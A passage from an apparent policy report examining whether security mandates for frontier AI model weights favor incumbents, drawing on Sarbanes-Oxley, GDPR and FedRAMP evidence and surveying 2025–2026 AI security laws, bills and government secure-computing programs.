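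Supporters of the audits expected costs to fall with practice. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared companies on either side of the $75 million line from 2004 to 2015. Companies required to have their controls audited paid about 50% more in audit fees and had about 25% more overhead. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then returned once regulators began checking auditors' work more strictly. The researchers found no evidence that the audits made financial statements more reliable.

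GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports a lower cost. When a company in its sample lost its exemption, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, and then generally leveled off. The sample had only 96 companies and doesn't represent all listed companies. But tracking the same companies before and after the change avoids a problem with comparing exempt and non-exempt companies, since companies may have chosen which group to be in.

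Iliev's *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) dealt with the same problem by using each company's float in 2002, before managers had reason to adjust it to the new rule. In a sample of 301 companies, compliance lowered the market value of small ones, even after counting any benefit to investors from better accounts.

A company can lose market value without leaving the market. Ewens and colleagues studied 21,066 venture-backed companies and estimated that removing Sarbanes-Oxley would have raised their average yearly chance of going public only from 0.95% to 0.96%, because many were small enough to be exempt. Removing all the rules in the study would have raised it to 1.4%, which would account for 7.4% of its decline from the pre-2000 level.

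They also found that the rules discouraged companies from going public but did little to make listed companies delist. A company that has already paid for its compliance system can't get that money back by delisting. A security mandate for AI could likewise deter new entrants without driving out incumbents, so the survival of every incumbent wouldn't show that the mandate had done no harm to competition.

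The exemptions work fairly well for accounting because most of the money at risk is in large companies. In May 2026, the SEC proposed raising the threshold for its top category from $700 million to $2 billion and exempting every company below it from the outside audit, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that the 19.2% of companies remaining in the top category hold 93.5% of the total float. An AI regulator couldn't exempt four-fifths of frontier developers and still prevent most of the harm, because a thief needs to steal only one developer's model.

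### Why websites kept Google and Facebook

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows how a rule can help large suppliers even when their customers make the decisions. The GDPR, which took effect on May 25, 2018, limits how organizations collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use to show advertisements, measure visits or host videos. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using software that made the visits appear to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site connected to. The average site used 14.5 vendors before the GDPR took effect and 12.4 a week after, with most of the drop coming within days of the deadline.

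The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding up the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. The index for web vendors rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and the index for advertising rose 25%. When sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, they kept Google's 98.9% of the time. In the equivalent social media cases, sites kept Facebook 87.2% of the time.

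Google and Facebook also lost business, but smaller vendors lost proportionally more. The share of sites that used Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. Without Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining vendors would have fallen slightly.

By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues put more weight on the first week's results because they had no suitable group of unaffected websites for comparison. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the law, so the December results could also reflect other changes.

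Legal uncertainty is one plausible reason sites favored the largest vendors. A website owner can't easily check whether a small advertising company handles data lawfully, and may assume that Google has enough lawyers to comply. Concentration rose by 19.3% among vendors that probably used personal data, which the law covers, and by only 5.6% among the others. It rose by similar amounts on sites with and without a known privacy pop-up, so visitors' reluctance to give consent to unfamiliar companies probably wasn't the cause.

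The size of the potential fine relative to European revenue also seems to have mattered. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. If a site earns $100 million a year, including $5 million from Europe, a fine of 4% of global revenue would take 80% of its European revenue. A site that earned everything in Europe would lose 4%.

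Still, sites may have kept the vendors that earned them the most money. In 2018, Google and Facebook hadn't joined the industry's system for passing on visitors' consent, so keeping them meant extra compliance work, but most sites kept them anyway. The study can't fully separate the effects of legal caution and product quality. European regulators also issued no fines over these practices until the end of 2020, which may help explain why sites added vendors again. A rule with regular inspections might have a longer-lasting effect.

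### Apps that disappeared

The largest estimate of the GDPR's effect on small developers comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run.

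The exits alone are weak evidence of concentration, since thousands of apps with hardly any users can disappear without changing the leaders' market shares. The fall in entry matters more. Nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so if half as many appear, some of the missing ones would probably have become popular.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Janßen and colleagues probably overestimated the exits, because they had no comparison group and left out a key variable. For example, if an app store removes abandoned apps in the same months that a privacy law takes effect, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count those removals as effects of the law. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group either, but they found a sudden change within days of the deadline, which is easier to attribute to the law than changes spread over several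 months.

Mert Demirer and colleagues later did use a comparison group, and found that European firms cut their data storage by 26% relative to similar American ones. They estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20% on average. Like a per-chip security cost, this increase favors large firms only if small ones pay a higher rate.

### Approval for government clouds

FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, has a high fixed cost and favors known suppliers. Cloud companies told congressional auditors that getting approved had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million, and it often took more than a year. For most of the program's history, a company also generally needed a government agency to sponsor its application. Sponsoring is work for the agency, so a startup could struggle to find a sponsor unless it already had government customers, who were hard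 to win without approval.

After more than a decade, FedRAMP had approved only a few hundred services. In 2025 it began testing a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and doesn't require an agency sponsor. FedRAMP approved more than 100 services that fiscal year, over twice as many as the year before, mostly by clearing a backlog under the older process. That total includes both startups' first approvals and large companies' repeat approvals, so it is a poor measure of competition. Dropping the sponsor requirement probably helps newcomers more than a lower fee would, because a startup can raise money more easily than it can persuade an agency to vouch for it.

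### Who gets to shape the rule

Incumbents' influence is the hardest channel to measure, and none of these studies isolates it. Large firms can gain from a rule that raises their rivals' costs more than their own, but small firms have influence too. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, they won years of delays and then a permanent exemption, and in 2012 Congress added a temporary one for many newly listed companies. If the SEC adopts its 2026 proposal, another 26.7% of listed companies will be exempt from the audit of their controls, according to Gibson Dunn.

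Thousands of small listed companies can complain to Congress, but the companies that might enter frontier AI in five years are few, and some don't exist yet. Nobody lobbies for them, so incumbents could have more influence over an AI security rule than large firms had over these laws.

Enforcement of the GDPR in 2018 gave websites little practical guidance, and the industry developed its own norms for complying. If an AI law merely required "industry best practice," the largest developers would set the standard through what they chose to build, perhaps without lobbying. A smaller company with a different but equally secure design would have to prove that it qualified.

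### When there are only a handful of developers

The fixed-cost channel applies most directly to frontier AI, where the costs are much larger. A $219,000 increase in audit fees is a nuisance to a listed company, whereas SL5 could have fixed costs of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A single exit would also increase concentration far more. Five developers of equal size have an HHI of 2,000. If one leaves and the other four divide its customers equally, the HHI rises to 2,500, an increase 20 times as large as the one that followed the GDPR.

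Legal uncertainty could favor established AI developers if customers were liable for using an insecure one. A bank that didn't know what "reasonable security" meant would probably choose OpenAI or Google over a newcomer. But a clear standard and a trustworthy certificate could reduce that advantage, because a newcomer could prove its security without having a reputation. A mandate could therefore help newcomers win customers even as it raised their costs, provided they could afford to get certified.

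Most research covers markets with many small firms because the methods need them. Dharmapala could detect 151 extra observations near a threshold only because there were more than a thousand others from which to estimate the expected distribution, and five developers are too few for that. Exemptions also give researchers a comparison group of similar firms that don't have to comply, but a rule that covered every frontier developer would leave no such group.

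Even a large effect could go unnoticed in such a small market. Suppose a new frontier developer would normally appear every two years on average, and a security mandate cuts that rate in half. Over six years, the expected number of entrants falls from three to 1.5. If only one appeared, the mandate might be responsible, but even without it there would be about a 20% chance of one or none. To find out sooner, a government would have to ask investors and would-be founders which projects they had abandoned and why, and some of them would have an interest in blaming the mandate.

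## Security duties in AI laws and bills, and whom they bind

Security rules for frontier AI specify who must comply and with what, though it may take years to measure how they affect entry into the field. As of December 2026, the American state laws that cover model weights require only large developers to protect them, and let those developers decide how good their security should be. Europe's rules also cover smaller companies and are more detailed. Congress is considering several bills that could go further.

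### RAND's four options

In a 2025 study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues compared ways to get AI developers to adopt stronger security. They reviewed American security rules for chemical plants, power grids, hospitals, card payments and other industries, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the cybersecurity field. Regulators rarely used their harshest penalties and usually gave noncompliant companies time to fix the problem. Even the programs that industries ran themselves relied on government authority for enforcement, and no AI industry group has that authority.

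| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law binding all developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Condition for selling AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues don't say which option is best, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI will become.

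They warn that overly strict standards could favor companies with more resources and keep smaller ones out of the market. This warning is based mainly on evidence from other industries, especially defense, where startups with fewer than 50 employees have called the security rules a significant barrier. The interviews covered which protections AI developers found hardest to implement and where the government could help, so they add little evidence about competition.

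### How SAFE-AI would work

Mitch and colleagues developed the first option into a detailed hypothetical regime called SAFE-AI, which is unrelated to the SAFE AI Act now before Congress. A new law would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into a regulator. Each developer would register its models and estimate the computing used to train them, and that amount would determine the developer's tier. The costs in the table assume chips that perform 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and rent for $2 an hour.

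| Tier | Training operations | Cost of that computing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $140 million | Defend against states, regular audits, government penetration tests |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | $140,000 to $140 million | Baseline controls, security plan, yearly audit |
| 3 | Under 10²³ | Under $140,000 | Baseline controls, self-certification |

Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare the security plan with what the developer did. Testers from the NSA or CISA could attack the systems of high-tier developers. Every developer would report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the regulator a summary of its security each quarter.

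The bottom tiers would burden small developers most. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the baseline controls could roughly match SL3, and even Tier 3 developers would have to meet them, so a university group that spent $50,000 training a model would need protection against criminal syndicates. Tier 2 would include GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If an audit cost as much as a small defense contractor's outside inspection, about $105,000, it would equal three-quarters of the computing cost of the cheapest Tier 2 model. The thresholds are only examples, and the regulator's board could exempt small models at little risk, since anyone can already download much better ones.

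The standards for Tier 1 would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. But the study's sample standard would require a developer to prevent sophisticated state attackers from getting its weights, and it makes no exception for those attackers' top-priority operations. A literal reading would require at least SL5, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year more. A developer would need to know which reading the regulator intended before designing a data center.

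A developer that failed an audit would first get a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical problem or 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, fines could start at $100,000 for a moderate violation and $10 million for a critical one. A critical violation could also add perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixed it. At those rates, fines for a critical violation would total $310 million 60 days after the deadline.

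However, Mitch and colleagues would cap a developer's total fines at a share of its yearly revenue, such as 2%. At 2%, a company with $1 billion in revenue would pay at most $20 million, and one with no revenue would pay nothing. A company with $30 billion would pay at most $600 million, less than half the $1.3 billion that SL5 cost the large developer in the earlier example. The regulator's main leverage would be its power to suspend training or deployment, which would do the most harm to a newcomer with no older models to sell.

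### Europe's security rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or about $14 million of computing on the assumptions above. The developer must then provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

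A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and anyone else the company should expect given its models' abilities. A frontier developer could hardly argue that this excludes states, but the code doesn't specify how well it must defend against them. A March 2025 draft set SL3 as the minimum, but the final version dropped that requirement. The code still lists measures such as tracking every copy of the weights, encrypting them and screening staff, though companies may use alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

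Small companies can follow simpler compliance rules, including exemptions from some reporting, but a small developer with a frontier model still has to protect its weights. A more useful allowance exempts a model from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This resembles the relief proposed for reactors that couldn't release much radiation.

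The AI Act's fines are harsher on small developers than SAFE-AI's would be. The Act's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a startup with €20 million in revenue could in principle be fined three-quarters of it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but its largest models still have to meet the AI Act's requirements.

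### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, almost certainly including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties." That phrase covers everyone from a careless contractor to a foreign spy agency, but the law sets no minimum level of protection.

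SB 53 also requires frontier developers of any size to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A government that stole a model for its own research might cause neither, in which case the developer wouldn't have to report the theft. Europe's code treats theft of the weights as a serious incident in itself and gives companies five days to report it.

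New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and it required protections against unauthorized access, including by "sophisticated actors." Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the text with that of California's SB 53. The amended law largely follows SB 53 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, so it no longer requires a safety framework from developers that spend heavily on computing but have less revenue than that. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that adds outside audits, according to Mills.

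### The FRONTIER Act

Among the federal bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules on size. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Democratic support. The July text uses the same 10²⁶ threshold for models and sorts their developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
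|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Report on each new model, report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organization |

Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. A large developer's framework must cover how it secures unpublished weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. The bill doesn't say which attackers the developer must guard against, but it directs a new Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. Those requirements could be little stricter than California's or close to SL4, so most of the effect on competition would depend on what the official decides.

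Unlike SB 53, the bill counts any theft of frontier weights as an incident, even if nobody gets hurt. A developer below the large tier would have to report a theft but wouldn't have to maintain specific defenses against one.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development or use for an initial 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

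Trahan, a Democrat who had cosponsored the original bill, released a revised version in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let states pass stronger laws and add a category for risks from AI that improves itself. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

### Testing models before release

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation. Mills writes that it directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of frontier models' hacking abilities, and that these tests would also help determine which models the order covers. The order explicitly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. By December, though, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The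 strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the administration's current approach in effect already requires approval before release.

Three bills would write government review into law:

- The American AI Security Act, which two House members from opposite parties introduced in September, would give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release. The agency would check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
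- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require a license to release an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and regulators could limit how fast a company's models improve.

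*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, describes the SAFE AI Act as covering "frontier labs" and gives no revenue or computing threshold. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills mainly on testing and on the power to block a release. Both concern what a model can do, and a model that passes every safety test could still be poorly protected against theft.

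Testing could make theft slightly easier, because evaluators with access to the weights become insiders. If each of ten evaluators had a 0.1% chance per year of helping a thief, together they would add about one percentage point to the developer's yearly risk of theft. This increase would be the same for developers of any size, but proportionally larger for a small developer with few insiders of its own.

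Waiting for approval also hurts a company with one model more than a company with several. Mills describes a case from June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned both models off worldwide. It still had older models to sell until the department lifted the restriction on June 30.

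None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

### Do the thresholds protect small developers?

| Rule | Who has to protect weights | Required protection | Attackers named |
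|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models over 10²⁵ operations | A goal the company sets, with listed measures | Insiders, non-state outsiders, others it expects |
| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million yearly revenue | Whatever the company's framework promises | Any internal or external party |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Large tier and above | The company's framework plus federal minimums | None |
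| SAFE-AI (RAND's example) | All registered developers | About SL3, rising to SL4 in Tier 1 | States, in Tier 1 |

The claim that security rules entrench incumbents is weak for the state laws. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year writing and updating its framework and documenting compliance. For companies above California's revenue threshold, that is at most 1% of revenue, and smaller developers pay less because they don't need a framework. But the burden is light mainly because the laws require so little security. A company could comply with SB 53 while aiming for no more than SL2, provided it was honest about that aim.

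The claim becomes much stronger if a regulator sets a demanding minimum. A developer that reaches the FRONTIER Act's large tier by spending $1 billion over three years spends about $333 million a year, and one that reaches the very large tier spends about $3.3 billion a year. The next table applies the earlier formula to these annual amounts, with per-chip security costs at 4%, and treats all of the spending as computing.

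| Fixed security cost per year | On entering the large tier | On entering the very large tier |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 19% | 5.5% |
| $500 million | 154% | 19% |

Requiring SL5 from the large tier up could therefore stop a developer from growing past that tier, even though smaller companies are exempt. If the requirement began at the very large tier, growing companies could probably afford it. But developers between the two thresholds could then train a frontier model that a state could steal, which would defeat much of the requirement's purpose.

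A company could also avoid the large tier by keeping its revenue below $50 million, because the tier covers only companies with both high revenue and high spending. Listed companies held down their public float to avoid audits, and an AI startup might similarly delay selling its model. A startup that never meant to sell access to its model could spend $30 billion without entering the tier. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to release no products until it had built superintelligence. The SL5 draft standard is written for companies that use their best models mostly for internal research, so a revenue test could miss the models that most need protection.

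The July text works against growing developers by counting security spending toward the $1 billion threshold. A company that spent $960 million on building models and $50 million on protecting them would enter the large tier because of its security spending. Congress could exclude security spending from the total.

Developers that already qualify when the law passes would also have a year to comply, whereas one that qualified in 2030 would have only 90 days. Ninety days is enough time to publish a framework but far too little to build shielded data centers. The later developer could see the threshold coming and start early, but it would then have to pay for security before the law required it. Under Stigler's definition, this is a barrier to entry, because today's leaders wouldn't have faced the same deadline. Giving every newly covered developer a year would remove the barrier.

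Computing thresholds have the opposite weakness. As training methods improve, a small team may match today's frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and so fall outside the rules. That would help competition, but a thief could steal a dangerous model from a company with no duty to guard it. The July text lets regulators raise the thresholds but not lower them.

### What companies and advocates asked for

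Lawmakers and lobbyists have cited the burden on small companies to argue both for these thresholds and against regulation. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the FRONTIER Act's sponsors as saying that the bill focuses on the largest developers because "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way." The sponsors also wanted uniform national rules, which could help small developers because complying with several different state laws is largely a fixed cost.

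Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and many startups, objected to SB 53 when California adopted it in 2025. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the law considered startups' needs but argued that regulating how AI is developed could drive them out of the market and entrench the biggest companies. Because the law has a revenue threshold of $500 million, this could happen only indirectly, for example if investors expected California to lower the threshold later.

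The leading developers disagreed about the state and European rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, to avoid duplication. Meta said Europe's code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Some European companies also objected. A group that included Mistral asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, though Mistral also agreed to sign the code.

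In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. If Hashim is right, the draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wants costly rules to keep competitors out. It would fit better with an attempt to get a weak standard passed to prevent stricter ones.

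Advocacy groups mostly wanted stronger rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, praised the July FRONTIER Act's audit requirements and its narrower limits on state laws, according to Capitol Releases. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years.

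Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether AI companies keep their own security promises, which is a serious problem for any law that relies on those promises. In the letter, they didn't ask for a minimum level of protection for model weights or discuss what their proposals would cost a small developer.

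## Government-provided secure computing and shared security services

A government could pay for much of the protection that AI models need and let several developers share it, instead of only requiring developers to protect their models. A small developer would then get some of the benefits of renting from a large commercial cloud, but its provider wouldn't sell AI models of its own. No government appears to offer this as of late 2026. Existing public computing programs mostly give scientists access to chips, and the best free security services go to defense contractors.

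### Nevo's plan for government-owned SL5 data centers

In 2025, Nevo proposed that the US government lead a national "sprint" to make SL5 possible, including three steps toward data centers that meet it:

1. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, would study whether such a data center is feasible. They would look for existing buildings to convert, write construction requirements and work out what legal authority they need.
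2. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would build small prototypes that could run finished models but not train new ones. Engineers would use them to test security equipment and train staff, and agencies could run sensitive work on them.
3. The government would build full-scale facilities with AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own them but share their operation with private partners, as it does at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

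The prototypes could also house a model in an emergency, if it turned out to be dangerous after training. That would help a small developer that couldn't afford an SL5 site in advance. But the weights would already have been in a less secure data center for months, and a state might have copied them there.

In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at close to $40 billion. At that price, and before any extra security, $30 billion would pay for only about three-quarters of a gigawatt, or one large site for several developers to share.

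Other parts of Nevo's plan don't require developers to share a building. The NSA and CISA would give developers better methods for finding flaws in their software, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop tools for rewriting insecure code. The government would also release some of the tamper-resistance technology it has kept to itself. Once these tools exist, sharing them with another developer costs little.

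### What governments are building

The US Department of Energy is offering parts of its former nuclear sites for AI data centers. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes projects at old uranium plants in Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, and at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The Paducah campus will have a capacity of 1.8 gigawatts and cost more than $100 billion, all of it private money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and operate it, and construction should finish in 2031.

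The government's main contribution to these projects is land. Brookfield will presumably choose its own customers, and the department's announcement doesn't set a security standard for them.

An earlier plan would have attached security conditions to leases of federal land. President Biden's January 2025 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Pentagon and the Energy Department to each look for at least three sites to lease for frontier AI data centers. According to the American Public Power Association, developers would have had to pay the full cost of construction and operation and meet stronger security requirements. President Trump replaced the order that July, which also ended its security conditions. The White House objected to the order's diversity and climate requirements, the National Law Review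 reports.

The Energy Department may still be able to add such conditions. In July 2026 it picked the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). In late August it was still working to complete the Portsmouth and Paducah leases, and had turned down proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, so it could concentrate on those leases (Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

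The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a program to speed up scientific research with AI. More than 15 agencies contribute to it, and the White House announced over $5 billion for it in July 2026 (Smith (2026), *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards (2026)) reports $2.4 billion for the mission's consortium in October. The mission's director was still asking Congress for more money in November (Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

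The American Science and Security Platform, the Genesis Mission's central computing system, exists for research rather than for protecting private developers' models. As part of the mission, the Energy Department asked researchers and companies in August for advice on building open-weight models (Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). These could help small developers, who could build on them without having to guard the published weights.

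The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in 2024, gives American researchers and teachers free computing time. It has a separate service for sensitive data such as medical records, but protecting patients' privacy is a different task from stopping a state from stealing model weights.

Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 550,000 chips, roughly a hundred times as many. The EU's planned "gigafactories", with about 100,000 chips each, would come closest to what a new frontier developer needs, though each would have less than a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2.

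| Program | Main users | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers on Energy Department land | The private operators' customers | Depends on the leases and operators |
| Genesis Mission | National laboratories, agencies and research partners | Federal cybersecurity rules |
| National AI Research Resource | US researchers and teachers | Ordinary research security, plus a service for private data |
| British AI Research Resource | Researchers and some small companies | Ordinary research security |
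| EU gigafactories | Companies and researchers | No announced RAND level |

None of these programs appears to promise SL4 or SL5, though the US government has more secure computers. In 2025, for example, Los Alamos National Laboratory ran an OpenAI model on a supercomputer that it moved to a classified network. This setup resembles one of Nevo's prototypes, but it serves government scientists, and OpenAI can't use it to develop its next model.

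### Services that need no new buildings

A government could help developers much sooner by lending them its experts. Mitch and colleagues recommend offering AI developers free penetration tests, which some US agencies already provide to defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Government testers can use classified intelligence to imitate a particular foreign spy agency. They can also test for longer. CISA's testers once spent eight months on one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

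Tests this thorough would need many more testers. Testing a dozen frontier developers for eight months each would keep eight teams busy all year, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025. Nevo wants tests every quarter, using break-ins, stolen employee credentials and software flaws that nobody else knows about. Mitch and colleagues note that developers may worry about exposing trade secrets or giving officials a reason to regulate them, and suggest starting with joint exercises in which the developer's security staff watch the attack as it happens.

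Threat intelligence is cheaper to share, but it isn't always useful. Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that some of what the government sends companies is irrelevant, and that companies deal with too many agencies. One wanted fewer technical details about individual attacks and more assessments to help executives decide how much to spend on security. Companies also need cleared staff and secure rooms to handle classified intelligence. Google already handles it, while newer developers may not be able to, so even a free service can favor an incumbent.

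The simplest option for staff vetting is for developers to send names to an agency, which checks them against government databases and replies with a pass or fail. Chemical plants once had to screen workers this way, and the program found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. A small developer would benefit from intelligence files it could never see. But an innocent person could lose a job over a mistaken match, and a spy the government didn't know about would pass.

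Defense contractors already get several of these services. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* lists four that are free to any company with an active Pentagon contract or access to the Pentagon's non-public information:

- a filter that blocks connections to malicious websites
- a search for weak points in the company's internet-facing systems
- threat intelligence that isn't public
- an AI tool that lets small businesses run their own penetration tests

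Signing up for the NSA center's services can take less than half an hour. The center had more than 100 partners after its first year, according to Executive Gov's *NSA Celebrates First Anniversary of Cyber Collaboration Center*, and more than 1,000 by May 2024 (NSA (2024)).

The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center runs a similar program, which had 1,300 member companies in May 2026 (Host (2026), in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*). Members pay only a few hundred dollars, for a certificate that lets them exchange encrypted email. If the companies eligible to join are roughly the 76,600 contractors that the Pentagon expected to need an outside CMMC inspection, fewer than 2% have joined. The center had briefly stopped admitting companies, but the small share still suggests that a low price isn't enough to make a security service popular.

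The NSA's services are available to AI developers that sell to the Pentagon but not to startups without defense work. Admitting every company training a frontier model would add perhaps a dozen customers to a program with more than 1,000. The security benefit would be modest, since a website filter won't stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, but the change would remove an advantage that incumbents get from their government contracts.

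### Dividing the cost

A shared data center could save developers far more than free services would. If *m* developers share a fixed security cost *F* equally, each pays *F*/*m*. Suppose five developers share the *F* of $500 million a year from the earlier example, one with a computing budget of $1 billion and four with budgets of $20 billion each. The percentages in the table are shares of those budgets.

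| How they pay | Small developer | Each large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Each builds its own | $500 million (50%) | $500 million (2.5%) |
| Equal shares | $100 million (10%) | $100 million (0.5%) |
| In proportion to computing | $6 million (0.6%) | $123 million (0.6%) |

Splitting the cost equally reduces the small developer's bill by $400 million, but it still pays twenty times as much per unit of computing as the large developers. Charging in proportion to computing removes that difference. Each large developer would still save $377 million compared with building its own site, so it has a reason to join under either rule.

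These savings are the most that sharing could achieve. Each developer would still need some security staff and would pay for the guards, shielding and chips that its share of the computing required. The arrangement also depends on the large developers staying. If one left, the bill for each of the other three would rise from $123 million to $164 million, which might persuade another to leave.

### One break-in, several models

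The disadvantage of sharing is that one successful break-in could expose all *m* models. Suppose a state has a yearly chance *r* of stealing the model from any one separate site, and a chance *s* of stealing everything from a shared one. If each stolen model does *L* dollars of damage, the expected yearly loss is *mrL* with separate sites and *msL* with a shared site. Sharing saves (*m* − 1)*F* in security costs, so it is worthwhile as long as

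*s* − *r* < (*m* − 1)*F* / (*mL*).

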